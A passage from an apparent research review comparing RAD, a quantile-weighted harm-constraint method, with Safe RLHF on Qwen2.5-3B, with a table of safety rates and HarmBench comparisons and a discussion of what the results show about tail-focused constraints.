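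Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if no quantile gets worse, which they say is typically nearly true by the end of training. They also offer versions that give the high quantiles more weight. A version that counts only the tail, as CVaR does, would reject the model in the example.

They compared these versions with Safe RLHF on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using three seeds. All the agents used the same reward and harm models. The table's second column gives the share of responses that the harm model rated safe. The last two columns come from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

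| Training method | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, all quantiles equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

Equal weights brought no improvement, as expected from the looser constraint. The versions that emphasise the tail did better, though for CVaR the difference on HarmBench is well within the variation between seeds. The CVaR version also had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF, and the reward model scored its responses as less helpful. Exponential and power weights kept helpfulness about the same, and their gains are the most likely to be real.

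RAD builds its distribution by scoring many responses with a scalar harm model and sorting the scores. The experiment therefore compares two limits on the same scores, and is stronger evidence for limiting the tail than for learning a distribution.

None of these studies trains two agents that differ only in whether their estimate of harm is a number or a distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared scalar and distributional scores but trained no language model with them, while Tetteh and Fleming trained agents but kept the quantile critics in every variant of OQ-SAC. SRPL's ablation held the data fixed, but its distribution was over the time to failure, and the agent already had a scalar cost critic.
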